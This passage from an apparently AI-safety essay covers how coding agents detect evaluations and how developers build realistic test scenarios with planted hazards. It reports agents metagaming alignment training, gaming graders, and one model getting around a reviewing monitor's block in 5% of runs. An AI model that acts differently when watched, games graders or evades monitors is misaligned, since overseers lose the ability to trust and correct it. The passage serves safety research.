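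Two newer methods change the model instead of the scenario. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds a direction for evaluation awareness in the internal activity of open-weight models, then adds or subtracts it as they run. A judge model scores how aware the resulting text seems. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a model contrasting beliefs to measure how much it seeks reward, and compares the problem to that of the agent that ran right instead of seeking the coin.

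Either method would work for studying destructive actions. A researcher could keep the disk, the request and the backups the same, raise or lower the agent's belief that it is being tested, and count how many files it destroys that have no other copy. Telling the agent that the machine is disposable wouldn't work, because deleting files on a disposable machine would do no harm.

### Starting from real work

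The most direct remedy is to stop inventing projects. Williams and colleagues take the beginning of a real session and let a new model continue it, with another model simulating the output of its tools. For coding sessions, they gave the simulator several aids:

- the original session, so that identical commands could return identical results
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in a container where the simulator could run commands
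- a database of past commands and their outputs
- read-only access to network services

A judge model then compared simulated and real continuations. A simulation won if the judge mistook it for the real one, so a 50% win rate is chance. The simulations won 49.5% of the time with all the aids and 11.6% without them. In OpenAI's later cards, where GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge, simulated coding sessions won 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra. The judge was right about 58% of the time, so an agent has fairly little to recognize. The drop from 49.5% may reflect a better judge.

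The copy of the code is especially useful for hazards because it includes untracked files. These aren't saved in the version history, so a careless `git clean` deletes them permanently. Without the copy, a generator would have to invent them.

Lim and Neo show that outsiders can do something similar with public data. They took the beginnings of 100 real coding sessions and had a model continue them, playing both the user and the computer and steering each session towards a chosen temptation. A judge compared a sample of 90 continuations with other real sessions and found the continuation more realistic 42% of the time. The original sessions scored 43%, and scenarios built from scratch scored 29%. The judge also saw the real beginning of each continuation, which must have raised the continuations' score.

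In five of the 900 continuations, the agent was unsure whether it was in a test. No agent asserted outright that it was. Three of the five cases involved the write-protected file, which suggests that a planted obstacle can itself be a sign of a test, though three is a very small number. A planted hazard could have the same effect.

Real sessions are hard to use. They contain private code, and the most representative ones belong to AI companies. A developer can't run an untested agent on the live services that a session used, so someone has to simulate them. Serious accidents are also rare. As Williams and colleagues point out, a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. Designers therefore still have to plant most hazards. These studies also only tested models on realistic sessions and didn't train any on them.

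### Several generators and several degrees of realism

Developers could also train on the output of several generators written by separate teams. A quirk of one generator, such as always dating commits a minute apart, would then appear in only part of the training. One reason to try this is the guard that let through nearly three times as many accidents on independently written hazards. Using several generators takes more programming and checking, and the benefit may be small if every team uses the same language model to write its files. All the projects would still be generated, and none of the experiments measured whether adding generators makes agents rely less on signs of a test.

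Designers can also vary a project's realism independently of the harm, as with folder names, so that some crude projects contain real hazards and some convincing ones contain safe twins. Agents might then treat a real machine as just a slightly more realistic project, but the most convincing generated project may still be far from a real one.

Ahlqvist and colleagues made simulations more convincing by having the model under test criticize each step, using the criticism to revise the step, and keeping the version that seemed most real. The share of simulations that GPT-5.5 mistook for real use rose from 1% to 6%, but the method took about as much compute as running the original simulation for 235 turns instead of 30. On coding tasks, running GPT-5.5 inside the software that programmers actually use with it raised the share from 0.1% to 3%. Combining the two methods raised it to 9%, so the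 model still recognized more than nine in ten simulations.

The revisions also weakened the scenarios. With GPT-5.5, a score for how closely the simulation followed its intended plan fell from 0.88 to 0.73. GPT-5.5 had considered the plan in only about 9% of its criticisms, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. A hazard generator can have the same problem, because most real folders aren't traps, so the easiest way to make a project look normal is to remove the hazard. Designers should run the careless script again after each round of revision to confirm that it still destroys something.

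Penalizing the agent for mentioning tests would be much easier, but the agent might stop mentioning them while still believing it is being tested. The developer would then have lost a way to measure the problem without solving it.

### Reasons and consequences

Developers can also try to teach an agent why it should be careful, hoping the reason will apply whether or not anyone is watching. OpenAI tried this by training Astra on varied examples of its principles. A test built after that training put the agent in a situation where a reviewing model had just blocked one of its actions. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI had also changed many other parts of the training, so the result can't be attributed to teaching reasons.

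Some evidence also suggests that such training can leave the old reasoning in place. On the impossible coding tasks, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% between the late capabilities stage and the released o3. They suggest that a model can get through alignment training by working out what each environment rewards. For example, an agent could give an excellent explanation of why backups matter because it expects a grader to look for one.

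Training the agent to check consequences has the advantage that the agent doesn't need to settle whether the situation is real. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability $q$ that the machine is real and a probability $p$ that a folder holds the only copy of its data. If destroying a real only copy costs 100 points, destroying one in an exercise costs nothing and a check costs 1, checking is worthwhile when

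$$100\,p\,q > 1.$$

With $p$ at 50%, the agent should check unless it is more than 98% sure that nothing is real. With $p$ at 2%, it should check only if it thinks the machine is more likely real than not. A developer can make the habit more robust by penalizing destruction as heavily in crude projects as in convincing ones, so that the agent is penalized for damage even when it correctly guesses that it is in an exercise. The drawback is that the agent checks more often, including in exercises where nothing is at stake.

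No experiment has tested whether a habit of checking learned this way carries over from exercises to real machines. Some training episodes could come from real work on the machines of willing users, with regular snapshots that the agent doesn't know about. Training would then include real machines as well as exercises, and any lost files could be restored. However, the users would have to let a developer inspect their disks, and accidents would be too rare to provide more than a small part of the training.
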